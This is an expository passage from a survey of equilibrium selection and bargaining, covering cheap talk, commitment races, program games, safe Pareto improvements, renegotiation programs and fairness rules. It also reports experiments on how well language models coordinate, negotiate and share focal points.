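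In Battle of the Sexes, sincere announcements can conflict. Player 1 can announce A while Player 2 announces B, and each would keep their word if the other believed it. Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, analysed games of this type, using firms deciding whether to enter a market with room for only one. He showed that talk can bring about partial coordination, but never complete coordination if the players' interests conflict even slightly.

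The version with payoffs of 10 and 7 shows why. Suppose both players name a place at the same time. They go there if they name the same one, and otherwise fall back on the mixed equilibrium, which is worth about 4.1 to each. Let t be the probability that a player names their own favourite. Naming it is worth 10(1 − t) + 4.1t, and naming the other player's favourite is worth 7t + 4.1(1 − t). These are equal when t is about 67%, so the players name the same place 44% of the time. If they can try again after a mismatch, the same calculation gives the results below.

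| Rounds of talk | Chance of meeting | Each player's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 4.1 |
| One | 71% | 6.1 |
| Two | 80% | 6.8 |
| Three | 82% | 6.99 |

Further rounds of talk add almost nothing to the players' expected payoffs. In this equilibrium each player must sometimes be willing to give way, and giving way never yields more than 7, so neither can expect more than 7 however long they talk.

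That figure is also the lowest payoff either player receives in any efficient outcome. According to *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, Rabin showed in 1994 that players who talk before a bargaining game are guaranteed at least their lowest efficient payoff if they know each other's strategies, apart from any randomising. If each knows only that the other is rational, the guarantee disappears, because both can keep naming their own favourite outcome, expecting the other to give way in the next round.

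Experiments with people fit Farrell's analysis fairly well. Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1989) had people play Battle of the Sexes once, with no messages, messages from one player, or one or three rounds of messages from both. Messages significantly increased how often players reached an equilibrium, and one-way messages worked best. Players clashed more often when both could send messages, although a single round still helped. A lone speaker solves the problem by choosing the equilibrium, but with payoffs of 10 and 7, the speaker gains 3 units more than the other player. Without an experimenter to assign the role, players would have to settle who gets it.

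When the players agree about which equilibrium is best, two-way talk can do better. *Communication in coordination games* reports an experiment in which two-way talk always led to the equilibrium best for both players in a game where one strategy was less risky than the other. In games that also had a cooperative strategy, two-way talk did not always reduce coordination failures.

### Commitment

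Schelling pointed out that a bargainer can gain by giving up the freedom to back down. If Player 1 visibly locks in a demand of 60, Player 2 no longer has to guess Player 1's demand and does best by demanding 40. The players avoid incompatible demands, and the first to commit gets the larger share. This works only if Player 2 sees the commitment before also committing.

Vincent Crawford (1982), and later Ellingsen and Miettinen (2008), studied bargaining in which both sides can make their demands irreversible. In a simple model, two negotiators divide 100, and each either locks in a demand of 60 or waits. If only one commits, the other accepts 40. If neither does, they split the sum evenly, and if both do, they get nothing. This is a form of Chicken, since each wants to commit only if the other waits. In the mixed equilibrium, each commits with probability 20%, so both commit in 4% of games.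 If the demand is 90 instead, each commits with probability 80%, and both commit in 64% of games.

Commitments that sometimes fail can make outcomes worse. Suppose an attempt to commit to demanding all 100 units succeeds 90% of the time and carries no penalty if it fails.

| | The other attempts to commit | The other waits |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt to commit | 9.5 | 95 |
| Wait | 5 | 50 |

The table shows one negotiator's expected payoff. Attempting to commit is better whatever the other does, so both attempt it, and 81% of the time both succeed and get nothing. With these numbers the game has only one equilibrium, so the ability to commit has replaced the selection problem with a dilemma like the Prisoner's Dilemma.

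If the first to commit wins, each side also has a reason to commit before it has thought much about the situation or learned much about the other side. Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes about risks from AI, called this a commitment race. Better reasoning may not solve this, because reasoning takes time and the other side may commit first.

In an April 2026 research agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk describes two AI systems that can each bind a successor to demand 60% of a contested resource. Each needs time to verify what the other has done, so both may lock in the demand before either sees that the other has done the same. Each could instead promise to drop its demand if it found that the other had made an incompatible one. But this promise would give the other a reason to demand more, so both might prefer to commit without it.

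### Programs that read each other

A commitment can also depend on the other side's commitment. In a program game, each player submits a computer program, the programs read each other's code, and each program then chooses its player's action. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player could submit the program "if the other program is identical to this one, cooperate; otherwise defect". If both submit it, both cooperate. Neither player gains by submitting a different program, because the other player's program would then defect.

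The same device supports many other outcomes, because commitment games have folk theorems much like those for repeated games. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) explains that the players still have to agree on one of these outcomes, and that which outcomes count as improvements depends on what each player expects to happen without an agreement. In Chicken, for example, two drivers who each expect the other to swerve will both turn down a coin toss to decide who swerves.

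*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé) uses the Scheduling Game to illustrate the difficulty. In this game, two people's AI assistants must agree on a meeting time.

| | Assistant 2 picks Slot 1 | Assistant 2 picks Slot 2 | Assistant 2 picks Slot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant 1 picks Slot 1 | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Assistant 1 picks Slot 2 | 0, 0 | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |
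| Assistant 1 picks Slot 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Player 1 might expect Player 2 to submit a flexible program that picks Slot 1 if the other program is "always Slot 1" and picks Slot 2 otherwise. This would be sensible for Player 2, since it avoids a mismatch with "always Slot 1" and still tries for Slot 2 against any other program. Player 1's best response is "always Slot 1", which earns 3. If Player 2 reasons the same way and submits "always Slot 2", the programs pick different slots and the players don't meet.

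Neither player has to be very confident that the other's program is flexible for this to happen. Suppose Player 1 thinks that Player 2's program is flexible with probability r and is otherwise "always Slot 2". Then "always Slot 1" has an expected payoff of 3r, while "always Slot 2" gives 1 for certain, so "always Slot 1" is better whenever r is above 1/3. The programs can read each other perfectly, but this doesn't help, because each player chose a program before seeing the other's, and both chose programs that ignore what they read.

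### Safe Pareto improvements

Players who cannot agree on an outcome may still be able to make a clash less damaging. Two countries that would otherwise fight over a territory could instead hold a lottery, with each country's chance of winning equal to its chance of winning the war. They would not need to agree on a fair division. In Fearon's $100 dispute, where the odds were even, the lottery would raise each country's expected payoff from $30 to $50.

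A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how players will play that leaves no player worse off than under their default play, whatever that default turns out to be. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, introduced the idea with an example of two countries that both want an oil-rich desert. Each country appoints a representative, who decides whether to demand the desert or yield it, and whether to raise an army.

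| | Demand, armed | Yield, armed | Demand, unarmed | Yield, unarmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand, armed | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| Yield, armed | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| Demand, unarmed | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| Yield, unarmed | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Raising an army is better whatever the other country does, so both representatives will arm. The remaining game is much like Chicken, and war breaks out if both demand the desert. The countries do not know how their representatives will play it.

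They can, however, instruct their representatives to stay unarmed and to treat two unarmed demands as if they gave each country −3. The representatives then face the same payoffs as in the armed game, so they should make the same choices between demanding and yielding. But if both demand the desert, each country gets 1 instead of the −3 it would get from war. Without the instruction, each representative demands the desert with probability 1/4 in the mixed equilibrium, so war breaks out one time in 16. The instruction raises each country's expected payoff from 0.75 to 1. Each country must make its instruction conditional on the other giving the same one, since an unarmed country would otherwise be easy to invade.

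Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that representatives never choose strictly dominated strategies, and that they play two games the same way if the games have the same structure. They call these assumptions very weak. The second is doubtful for human representatives, because the experiments on focal points found that people play games with identical payoffs differently when the labels change. People might demand the desert more readily when they know no army is involved. The assumption is more reasonable for representatives who attend only to payoffs.

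Later work looks for other ways to make such improvements. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies promises that others can check by watching the game, such as a promise not to take certain actions. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) applies the idea to a third party who must decide which of two games others will play, without knowing which equilibrium they would reach in either.

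Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) let players sell the risk of a clash to an outside bettor. The players first commit to what they will really do for each combination of choices, then make those choices in a "token game", for instance by writing them on paper. In the demand game, the negotiators write down their demands but together always claim the full 100 units. They keep what their written demands would have earned them and give the rest to the bettor, who has paid for this in advance. If both write down 60, they get nothing, as they would without the scheme, and the bettor gets all 100.

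Suppose the negotiators follow the mediator described earlier, under whom both demand 60 one time in ten and both demand 40 one time in ten. The bettor expects to receive 100 units in the first case and 20 in the second, or 12 on average. If the bettor pays 12 and the negotiators split it equally, each one's expected payoff rises from 44 to 50, the most that both could get. Neither negotiator knows what the other will demand, and they need to agree only on how to divide the bettor's payment.

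The scheme needs something like money that players can transfer without loss, and a bettor who cannot influence their choices. The negotiators also should not learn the price before they write their demands, because they could infer from a high price that the bettor expected a clash. Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume that some bettor gives every plausible outcome a positive probability and will pay for a bet with positive expected value. They show that the scheme then fails only in games where all the plausible outcomes have the same total payoff and no other outcome has a higher one.

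In further tests on 50,000 random two-player games of each size from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, letting players pay each other made safe improvements that need no bettor much more common than under earlier methods. But it tended to make agreeing on which improvement to use harder, because payments can shift the gains from one player to the other.

### Renegotiation programs

The countries in the desert example gave their instructions jointly. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé ask what players would do if each had their own beliefs about the other and submitted a program independently. They allow a subjective equilibrium, in which these beliefs may be wrong. Their basic tool is a renegotiation program, which contains a default program and a rule that proposes improvements on bad outcomes. It runs as follows:

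1. Read the other program. If it is not a renegotiation program, play the default against it and stop.
2. Otherwise, work out what the two defaults would do against each other.
3. Find the improvement on that outcome that each program's rule proposes.
4. If the two proposals are the same, play your part of the improved outcome.
5. If they differ, do what your default would have done.

The second step runs only the defaults, which by assumption always finish, so the programs don't end up simulating each other forever. In the Scheduling Game, both defaults might be the stubborn programs that clashed. If both rules replace any mismatch with a meeting in Slot 3, each player gets 1 instead of 0.

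A player might worry that willingness to renegotiate would weaken their bargaining position. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé therefore assume that players are certain renegotiation won't be punished. If two programs fail to renegotiate, each must treat the other exactly as it would have treated the other's default. Under this assumption, adding a renegotiation rule to a program cannot leave a player worse off, because the result is the same as before if renegotiation fails and at least as good for both players if it succeeds. Players who choose the more cooperative program when they expect to do equally well either way will therefore always use some renegotiation program.

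However, the players may not use the same rule. Player 1's rule could replace a mismatch with Slot 1 while Player 2's replaces it with Slot 2. The proposals then differ, and the players don't meet. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the safe Pareto improvement (SPI) selection problem. The players face the original bargaining problem again, this time over which rule to use.

### The Pareto meet minimum

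DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé offer a partial solution. Each program announces a set of improvements it would accept, rather than proposing a single one. If the sets overlap, both programs use the same rule to pick an efficient point from the overlap. The players must share this rule, but choosing it is a pure coordination problem, because whatever a player could get under one rule, they could also get under another by announcing a different set.

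The solution guarantees each player at least the Pareto meet minimum, the lowest payoff that player receives in any efficient outcome. In the Scheduling Game, the efficient outcomes have payoffs (3, 1) and (1, 3). Each player's lowest payoff is 1, so the Pareto meet minimum is (1, 1), the same as the payoffs in Slot 3.

To see how the players secure it, suppose they can also agree on lotteries between slots, which make payoffs between those in the table possible. Their defaults have clashed, so both would get 0. Player 1 could also accept every outcome that gives Player 2 exactly 1 and Player 1 at least 1. None of these gives Player 2 more than conceding Slot 1 would, so Player 2 cannot profit by bargaining harder to reach them. Player 1 therefore loses nothing by accepting them. By the same reasoning, Player 2 can accept every outcome that gives Player 1 exactly 1 and Player 2 at least 1.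 Both sets of added outcomes include (1, 1), so the programs always find an agreement at least that good.

Player 1 should not make the offer to every version of Player 2. Some versions might have accepted an outcome better for Player 1, and if (1, 1) were also available, the shared rule might pick that instead. The sets therefore have to depend on the other program, with Player 1 adding the extra outcomes only where the result would otherwise have been worse than the Pareto meet minimum for at least one player.

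The value of this guarantee depends on the game. In the Scheduling Game, it recovers 2 of the 4 units lost in a mismatch. In the negotiators' demand game, it recovers nothing, because some efficient divisions leave a player with 0, which is no better than a clash. The guarantee matters most when conflict is worse than total surrender. If incompatible demands started a war in which each negotiator lost 1,000 units, a guarantee of at least 0 would be very valuable.

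DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé prove that players may not do better by renegotiating several times, with each round starting from the result of the last, even if every round makes both strictly better off. In the Scheduling Game with lotteries, the proof works roughly like this. Player 1 plans ten rounds of offers, each raising what Player 2 can get by 0.01, until it reaches 1.1 from a start of 1. Player 1 believes that Player 2 will make much larger concessions, which by the last round will let Player 1 have at least 2.9. Since (2.9, 1.1) is efficient, Player 1 expects to get almost everything in return for a concession of 0.1.

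Player 1's plan is a best response given these beliefs. Player 1 thinks that Player 2 will most likely stop at exactly 2.9, in which case a smaller final offer would leave no agreement in the last round, and Player 1 would get at most about 2.7. Conceding more than 0.1 would gain nothing. But if Player 2 has the same beliefs about Player 1, both make tiny offers and finish with at most 1.1 each, although a fair coin toss between Slots 1 and 2 would have given them 2 each. Replacing 0.1 with a smaller number brings the result as close to (1, 1) as we like, so no higher guarantee is possible under the same assumptions.

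Like two bold negotiators, the players in the proof each wrongly expect the other to give way. Renegotiation limits their losses but does not make their expectations agree.

### What the guarantee depends on

The guarantee assumes that each player can read the other's program exactly and can recognise from the code whether it renegotiates. This includes telling what the program would have done against a different opponent. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda, players who could not verify this might fear that others would exploit their offers. The agenda also notes that the published proof has players commit simultaneously. In unpublished work, the Center's researchers found that the core argument does not seem to need this, but they have yet to check it carefully.

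The assumptions about punishment are harder to assess. The argument for them is that a player who bargained harder against renegotiators would lose the fallback outcome, defeating the purpose. This assumes that players respond to the details of each other's programs. If they looked only at whether the other side renegotiates, they might treat every renegotiator as an easy target. The agenda also identifies a flaw in the set-based program as published. It offers the fallback to any opponent that uses the same general type of program, even one that has become more aggressive, so the opponent has little to lose by being aggressive. Limiting the offer to opponents that have not become more aggressive appears to fix this, but the researchers had not confirmed it formally.

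Renegotiation may also encourage players to take more risks, as insurance does. A player who knows that renegotiation will soften a clash may choose a more demanding default. The agenda discusses two conditions that could reassure the other side. Under "participation independence", a player makes the same demands whether or not the other side takes part in the improvement. Under "foreknowledge independence", those demands must also be the ones the player would have chosen knowing beforehand that the other side would not take part. Someone who demands 60 from everybody, but would have demanded only 50 without the prospect of renegotiation, meets the first condition but violates the second. It is an open question which condition the other side would insist on.

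Players can also rule out these improvements before they have thought of them. In the agenda's example, an AI developer forbids its system to change its own values without human approval. This is a reasonable precaution, but it could prevent the system from adopting a surrogate goal, a new and harmless concern that gives threateners something to target instead of what the system really values. If a war had killed everyone who could approve the change, the system could never adopt one.

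### Refusing unfair offers some of the time

Renegotiation starts after the players' defaults have clashed, while another approach tries to remove the incentive to make excessive demands. In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, Yudkowsky (2013) considers two players in a four-round Prisoner's Dilemma, who get 12 each if they always cooperate and 8 each if they always defect. You regard (12, 12) as fair, but the other player proposes a plan that gives you 9 and them 14. If you accept, everyone who can read your program will propose the same thing. Yudkowsky suggests that you refuse, but that you could accept a bargain such as (10, 11). You think this is unfair too, but the other player gets 11 instead of the 12 they would get under the plan you consider fair, so they gain nothing by insisting on their own idea of fairness.

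Yudkowsky later added randomness to the rule in *planecrash*, a work of fiction. Suppose you think an even split of 100 units is fair, and a proposer offers you 40 and keeps 60. You accept with a probability just under 5/6, so the proposer expects slightly less than 60 × 5/6 = 50 and would have done better to offer you half. In general, you accept with a probability just under 50 divided by what the proposer keeps.

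| Proposer keeps | You accept with probability just under | Proposer's expected payoff | Your expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Always accept | 50 | 50 |
| 60 | 83% | Just under 50 | 33 |
| 70 | 71% | Just under 50 | 21 |
| 80 | 63% | Just under 50 | 13 |
| 90 | 56% | Just under 50 | 6 |

You accept more than half the time even when the proposer keeps 90, so the rule wastes much less than refusing every unfair offer. If the proposer would lose a lot from a breakdown, a small chance of refusal is enough. For example, if each side would lose 1,000 units, you need to refuse an offer of 40 only about 1% of the time. The rule also removes the advantage of committing first, because a proposer who locked in a demand of 60 before you had said anything would face the same chance of refusal as one who did so afterwards.

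This works only if the proposer knows your rule and believes you will follow it. Once the offer is made, accepting 40 is better than getting nothing, so a player who chose a best response at that point would always accept. You therefore need a way to commit to refusing some of the time, perhaps by submitting a program that others can read.

The rule also needs a standard of fairness, which Yudkowsky explicitly takes as given. If the proposer is only testing how much they can get, they will learn to offer 50 and nothing will be lost. But suppose the proposer sincerely believes that 60–40 is fair, as someone who follows a different bargaining solution might. The offer then fails one time in six, even though neither side is trying to exploit the other. On average the proposer gets 50, you get 33, and 17 units are lost. If you also believe that you deserve 60, you will accept the proposer's offer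 of 40 only two-thirds of the time, and on average a third of the total is lost.

A player cannot make an exception for sincere proposers unless it can recognise them, because insincere proposers would also claim to be sincere. *Cooperative Oracles* (2017) generalises the idea to games with any number of players. Each player has a "fair set" of outcomes in which they do not feel exploited, but still judges fairness by their own standard.

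A commenter on Yudkowsky's original post proposed a less wasteful version, in which each player gets the share that the other player considers fair for them. If you favour 50–50 and the proposer favours 60–40, the proposer gets 50, you get 40, and only 10 units go to waste. But your share now depends entirely on the proposer's standard, so by claiming that 70–30 is fair, the proposer could cut your share to 30 and still receive 50. Another commenter pointed out that players could threaten to do this without losing anything themselves. Yudkowsky's version prevents this by slightly reducing the proposer's payoff for every increase in their claim, but it also reduces the payoffs of two sincere players who disagree about fairness.

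## Whether more capable AI systems coordinate better

A more capable negotiator could be better at working out which demands are compatible and what each is worth. It could also be better at predicting what the other player will demand, and more likely to share a selection rule with them, such as "split everything evenly". Our two negotiators already know the game perfectly, so they could gain only from better predictions or a shared rule.

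*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* predicts that greater capability will ease failures between agents with the same goals, but warns that it may worsen failures between agents with different goals, because their interests conflict with the outcome that would be best for the group. The survey lists incompatible demands on a resource as a cause of the second kind, so greater capability may make failure worse for our negotiators. Most experiments on AI systems measure the three abilities together, so a good score can have several explanations.

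### Knowledge of the game

*GENSTRAT* (2026) comes close to measuring only knowledge of the game. Ten language models played 27 games against an opponent that followed an exact equilibrium strategy. The three weakest lost almost a chip per deal, while one model almost always chose an equilibrium action. Where the equilibrium required randomising, no model used the right probabilities. A model could improve at these games and still fail to predict which of several equilibria its partner would play.

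Some group failures do come from playing the game badly. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), copies of a model each start with 40 units and can pay into a common fund. If the fund misses its target, the players lose what they have left with probability p. In the equilibrium where nobody pays, each player keeps 40(1 − p) on average, and in every equilibrium that reaches the target, the players keep an average of 20. Both kinds of equilibrium exist when p is above 0.5. In that range, copies of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B did worse than the worst equilibrium in every game, because they paid and still missed the target. Copies of xAI's Grok 4.20 did so in 93% of games, mostly by paying too much, and copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 25%. Copies of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite never did.

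When p is below 0.5, paying nothing is the only equilibrium. Four of the five models did worse than that equilibrium in every game, and GPT-5.6 Luna did worse in 80% of games. This cannot be an equilibrium selection failure, because there was only one equilibrium.

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* is the broadest comparison across developers, covering 25 models from seven companies. Its six coordination games are two versions each of Battle of the Sexes and Stag Hunt, a focal-point game, and matching pennies. Across all six, models matched their partner's choice in 62% to 85% of rounds. The standard deviation between models was only 6% of the average, and it was 2% among Anthropic's models, 2% among OpenAI's and 7% among Google's. The cheapest models coordinated about as well as models that cost 30 times as much to run.

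The models differed far more in how often they cooperated in games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. Cooperation fell from 50% for OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for its later GPT-5 Nano, and rose from 8% for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57% for Gemini 3 Flash. A partner's experience with one generation would have been a poor guide to the next.

But the single coordination rate is a poor guide to equilibrium selection. It counts two hunters who both hunt hare as a success, and it includes matching pennies, where one player wants the choices to differ. The games also lasted ten or twenty rounds, so players could adapt to each other. The nine most advanced models played only against fixed strategies, such as "always choose A" or "alternate between A and B". A model can match these by spotting the pattern and predicting the next move, without any shared rule.

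The same study included the Nash demand game, in which both players get nothing if their demands add up to more than the sum available. Anthropic's models demanded 32% to 41% of the sum on average, so two of them would usually avoid that outcome but leave part of the sum unclaimed.

### Modelling the other player

*Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata et al., 2025) found that OpenAI's GPT-4 did badly in repeated Battle of the Sexes. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4 chose its own preferred option in every round instead of taking turns, as people typically do. It coordinated significantly better when the researchers had it predict the other player's move before choosing. This prompt gave GPT-4 no new information about the game or its partner, so it seems the model could already make useful predictions but was not acting on them.

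Later tests gave models no history on which to base such predictions. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026), language models played a single round without communication, each told that its partner was a copy of itself. In most types of two-player game, many models did better than the Nash equilibrium used as a baseline. But open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, did worse than the baseline in Battle of the Sexes and in games where the players have to choose different actions. Larger models were not reliably better. In team games with three actions, most models did worse than the baseline.

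Knowing that they reason identically helps two players make the same choice when their preferences don't conflict, but in Battle of the Sexes, where their preferences do conflict, identical reasoning can lead them to make different choices.

*Theory of Scene* (2026) distinguishes predicting a partner's action from sharing a rule with the partner. When both agents run on the same model, each tends to predict that the other will do what it intends to do itself, and they stay stuck. Pairing the main model with a capable model from a different family helped every method the paper compared with its own, but pairing it with a weaker model did not significantly help any of them. Prediction therefore required a partner that was both different and competent.

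In the paper's own method, both agents derive a convention from the situation they can both see. The method worked equally well with either partner, since the partner only had to read the scene and apply the same rule. Capability mattered for applying the rule, but the agents shared the rule because the researchers gave it to both.

Repeated play does not remove the need for such a rule. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) studies when reasoning agents approach equilibrium behaviour over many rounds, using copies of one Qwen model in Battle of the Sexes and other games. It predicts convergence to a particular cooperative equilibrium only after the "frictions" of selecting one have been reduced. This fits Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, which guarantees an equilibrium but does not specify which one.

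### Agents trained apart

In zero-shot coordination, agents must coordinate with a partner they have never met. Much of the research on it uses Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other a limited number of hints. Agents that learn by playing with copies of themselves develop private conventions about what a hint means. They score well together, but *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI* (2026) describes how they fail with partners trained separately. More practice with the same partner would only make them better at their own conventions.

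Hu and colleagues (2020) proposed a remedy in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*. In their simplest example, two players each choose one of ten levers and receive a reward only if they choose the same one. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. An agent trained with its own copy settles on one of the nine. Two such agents trained separately will match about one time in nine, for an average reward of 0.11. Other-play instead trains each agent to do well with a partner who may label equivalent options differently. The agent then can't tell the nine levers apart, so it learns to pull the tenth and gets 0.9. According to *The Convention Gap* (2026), other-play agents also scored higher than ordinary self-play agents when they played Hanabi with people.

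Treutlein and colleagues (2021) showed in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* that other-play does not always solve the problem, because several incompatible strategies can be equally good by its standard and two agents may learn different ones. A tie-breaking rule fixes this if both agents use it, but zero-shot coordination was supposed to work without an arbitrary shared rule. The agents' developers must also have already agreed to use other-play. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) raises the question of whether such methods still work when developers implement them differently.

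Language models have since introduced a new version of the problem, because they have habits from training even though nobody trained them for the game. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) tests this with a game called Cat and Dog. One agent knows which animal is behind a wall, and its partner has to identify it. The first agent can signal with a light, but the rules don't specify whether "on" means cat or dog. It can also remove the wall for a guaranteed reward of 5.

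Pairs of different models scored well below 5, so they would have done better by always removing the wall. Google's Gemini 3 Pro consistently used "on" to mean cat, so it could coordinate with itself. But that convention is useless with a partner that interprets the light the other way.

Removing the wall is sensible for an agent that doesn't know its partner's convention, so how often a model removes it is some evidence of whether the model recognises that it may lack a shared rule. More reasoning effort made Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and xAI's Grok 4.5 remove the wall more often, but OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than the older GPT-5.2. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which has about a trillion parameters, performed significantly worse overall than a Qwen model with 14 billion. The study also had models write programs to play for them, and programs written separately tended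 to use incompatible strategies.

### Agents with different ideas of fairness

In Cat and Dog, neither agent cares what the light means. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) studies agents that do care which equilibrium they reach, in games including an uneven Battle of the Sexes.

| | Player 2 chooses B | Player 2 chooses S |
|---|---|---|
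| Player 1 chooses B | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1 chooses S | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

The total payoff is largest, at 5, when both players choose B, while the worse-off player does best when both choose S, getting 2 instead of 1. A fair coin toss between these outcomes gives average payoffs of 3 and 1.5, which have the largest product, as the Nash bargaining solution requires. Each of the three options follows from a reasonable principle, but the payoffs do not determine which principle to use.

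Stastny and colleagues trained agents to maximise a welfare function, which scores outcomes by how good they are for the players together. Some agents maximised the total payoff, while others also gave weight to equality. The agents then played with separately trained partners in a more complicated game, in which two players move around a grid and collect coins. Collecting certain coins together gives the largest total but benefits one player more. Each agent knew the other's rewards, which is close to our case of fully informed players. The table scores each pair from 0, a complete failure to cooperate, to 1, the best result by either standard.

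| | Player 2 maximises the total | Player 2 also values equality |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 maximises the total | 0.82 | 0.12 |
| Player 1 also values equality | 0.92 | 0.95 |

One mismatched pair did terribly and the other did well. A likely explanation is that each agent in the bad pair used a principle that favoured itself, while each agent in the good pair used one that favoured the other agent. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions conflicted in the same way when each player used the rule that favoured that player.

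The agents could punish a partner that stopped cooperating, but they sometimes mistook disagreement for cheating and punished a partner that was faithfully following a different welfare function, which also made matters worse. Separately trained agents usually cooperated without difficulty in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, which has one obvious way to cooperate.

Stastny and colleagues then let agents switch between the two welfare functions when they detected this kind of disagreement. Two of these flexible agents scored 0.91. When Player 1 only maximised the total, making Player 2 flexible raised the score from 0.12 to 0.69. But a flexible agent ends up adopting a rigid partner's welfare function, so a developer who expects flexible partners has a reason to build a rigid agent.

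More recently, *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) paired language models from different companies in negotiations. As a buyer, GPT-5.2 got 37.9% of the gains from trade when the seller was also GPT-5.2, but 54.7% against sellers from other companies. Gemini 3 Pro got 66.7% as a buyer against other companies' models, and Qwen3-Max kept only 27.3% as a seller. The negotiators had private information, so their failures could have causes other than equilibrium selection, and the percentages measure how they divided the gains, not how often they reached a deal. Still, the results suggest that when bargaining styles clash, one side may give way, as when only one of Stastny and colleagues' agents is flexible.

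### Focal points among language models

Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) ran the most detailed test of whether models share focal points, in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*. They gave more than 20 models the 14 questions that Bardsley and colleagues had put to people in Amsterdam and the 14 they had put to people in Nottingham. Models either picked any option they liked, guessed another player's choice, or tried to coordinate with a partner. Each model answered every question 90 times, with the options in three orders.

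The scores below are the coordination index multiplied by the number of options, so choosing at random gives about 1. On a question with five options, a score of 2.5 means two players match half the time. The Llama models come from Meta. The researchers pooled the answers of large models within each family.

| | People | Llama models | Qwen models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, picking freely | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
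| Amsterdam, trying to coordinate | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham, picking freely | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Nottingham, trying to coordinate | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

People gained a great deal from trying to coordinate, while the models' scores rose by only 0.15 to 0.29. The models agreed mostly because they tend to give the same answers even when they aren't trying to coordinate. This tendency is a kind of shared rule, but it involves little reasoning about the partner.

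When the researchers pooled seven models from different families, the models remained competitive with people in Amsterdam, but people clearly did better in Nottingham. Partners from the same family coordinated substantially better than partners from different ones. For Nottingham, the paper's text says people did better than even models from a single family, which conflicts with the scores above, where the Llama models did better than people and the Qwen models slightly worse.

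Individual questions show how competent players can fail to coordinate. When people tried to guess a partner's choice among 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, they mostly said 2000. Many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime number on the list, a property that stands out only to someone who checks for primes. When the options were four US states and the Canadian province of Ontario, people trying to coordinate mostly chose Florida. Models that the researchers had urged to choose the odd one out mostly chose Ontario, and scored 2.86 against 2.88 for people. The two groups coordinated about equally well among themselves, but a person paired with a model would usually have failed.

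Aharon and colleagues varied the reasoning effort of GPT-oss, a pair of open-weight models from OpenAI with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters, and found that more reasoning did not help and sometimes lowered the score. The larger model often wrote an elaborate argument and then chose the first option in the list, although the order was random. With high effort and a prompt about Nottingham, it often chose 1978 because the local football club, Nottingham Forest, won the league that year. That reason helps the players coordinate only if the partner thinks of it too.

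Prompting the models to answer as someone from Nottingham with a partner from the same city raised Llama's Nottingham score from 2.50 to 2.66 and Qwen's from 2.14 to 2.31. The equivalent prompt for Amsterdam raised Qwen's score from 1.92 to 2.80. The prompt also made models from different families coordinate at least as well as people. It worked by directing every model to the same source of clues, rather than by making any of them reason more.

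Even under the cultural prompt, the larger GPT-oss model did not fully align with people. Aharon and colleagues mixed its answers with people's and compared the coordination score with that of people alone. In Nottingham, the mixed group scored 0.87 lower under the ordinary prompt and 0.49 lower under the cultural one. In Amsterdam, it scored 0.54 and 0.09 lower, respectively.

Model size did help in a game called the Bargaining Table. Two players see discs of different values on a nine-by-nine board, and each secretly assigns every disc to themselves or the other player. If they agree about a disc, the chosen player gets its value, and if they disagree, both lose 20% of it. With five discs there are 32 equilibria, one for each way of assigning all the discs. GPT-oss played against the recorded choices of students. The students' average payoff was 18.8 with the smaller model and 32.0 with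 the larger one, while the model's own payoff stayed at about 28.5. The larger model played much like a strategy that gives each disc to the nearer player, so it seems to have been better at finding a clue that people also use. More reasoning effort again made little difference, with combined payoffs of 53.1 at low effort, 55.1 at medium and 53.6 at high.

### Shared training or separate conventions

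These results may suggest that language models will coordinate well because they learn from much the same text. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) provides some evidence from a study in which people and models named an athlete or a car maker, either freely or while trying to coordinate. We can use the most common answers to estimate how often two randomly chosen answers would match.

| | Two people | Two models |
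|---|---|---|
| Car maker, answering freely | 15% | 85% |
| Car maker, trying to coordinate | 30% | 96% |
| Athlete, answering freely | 10% | 48% |
| Athlete, trying to coordinate | 14% | 29% |

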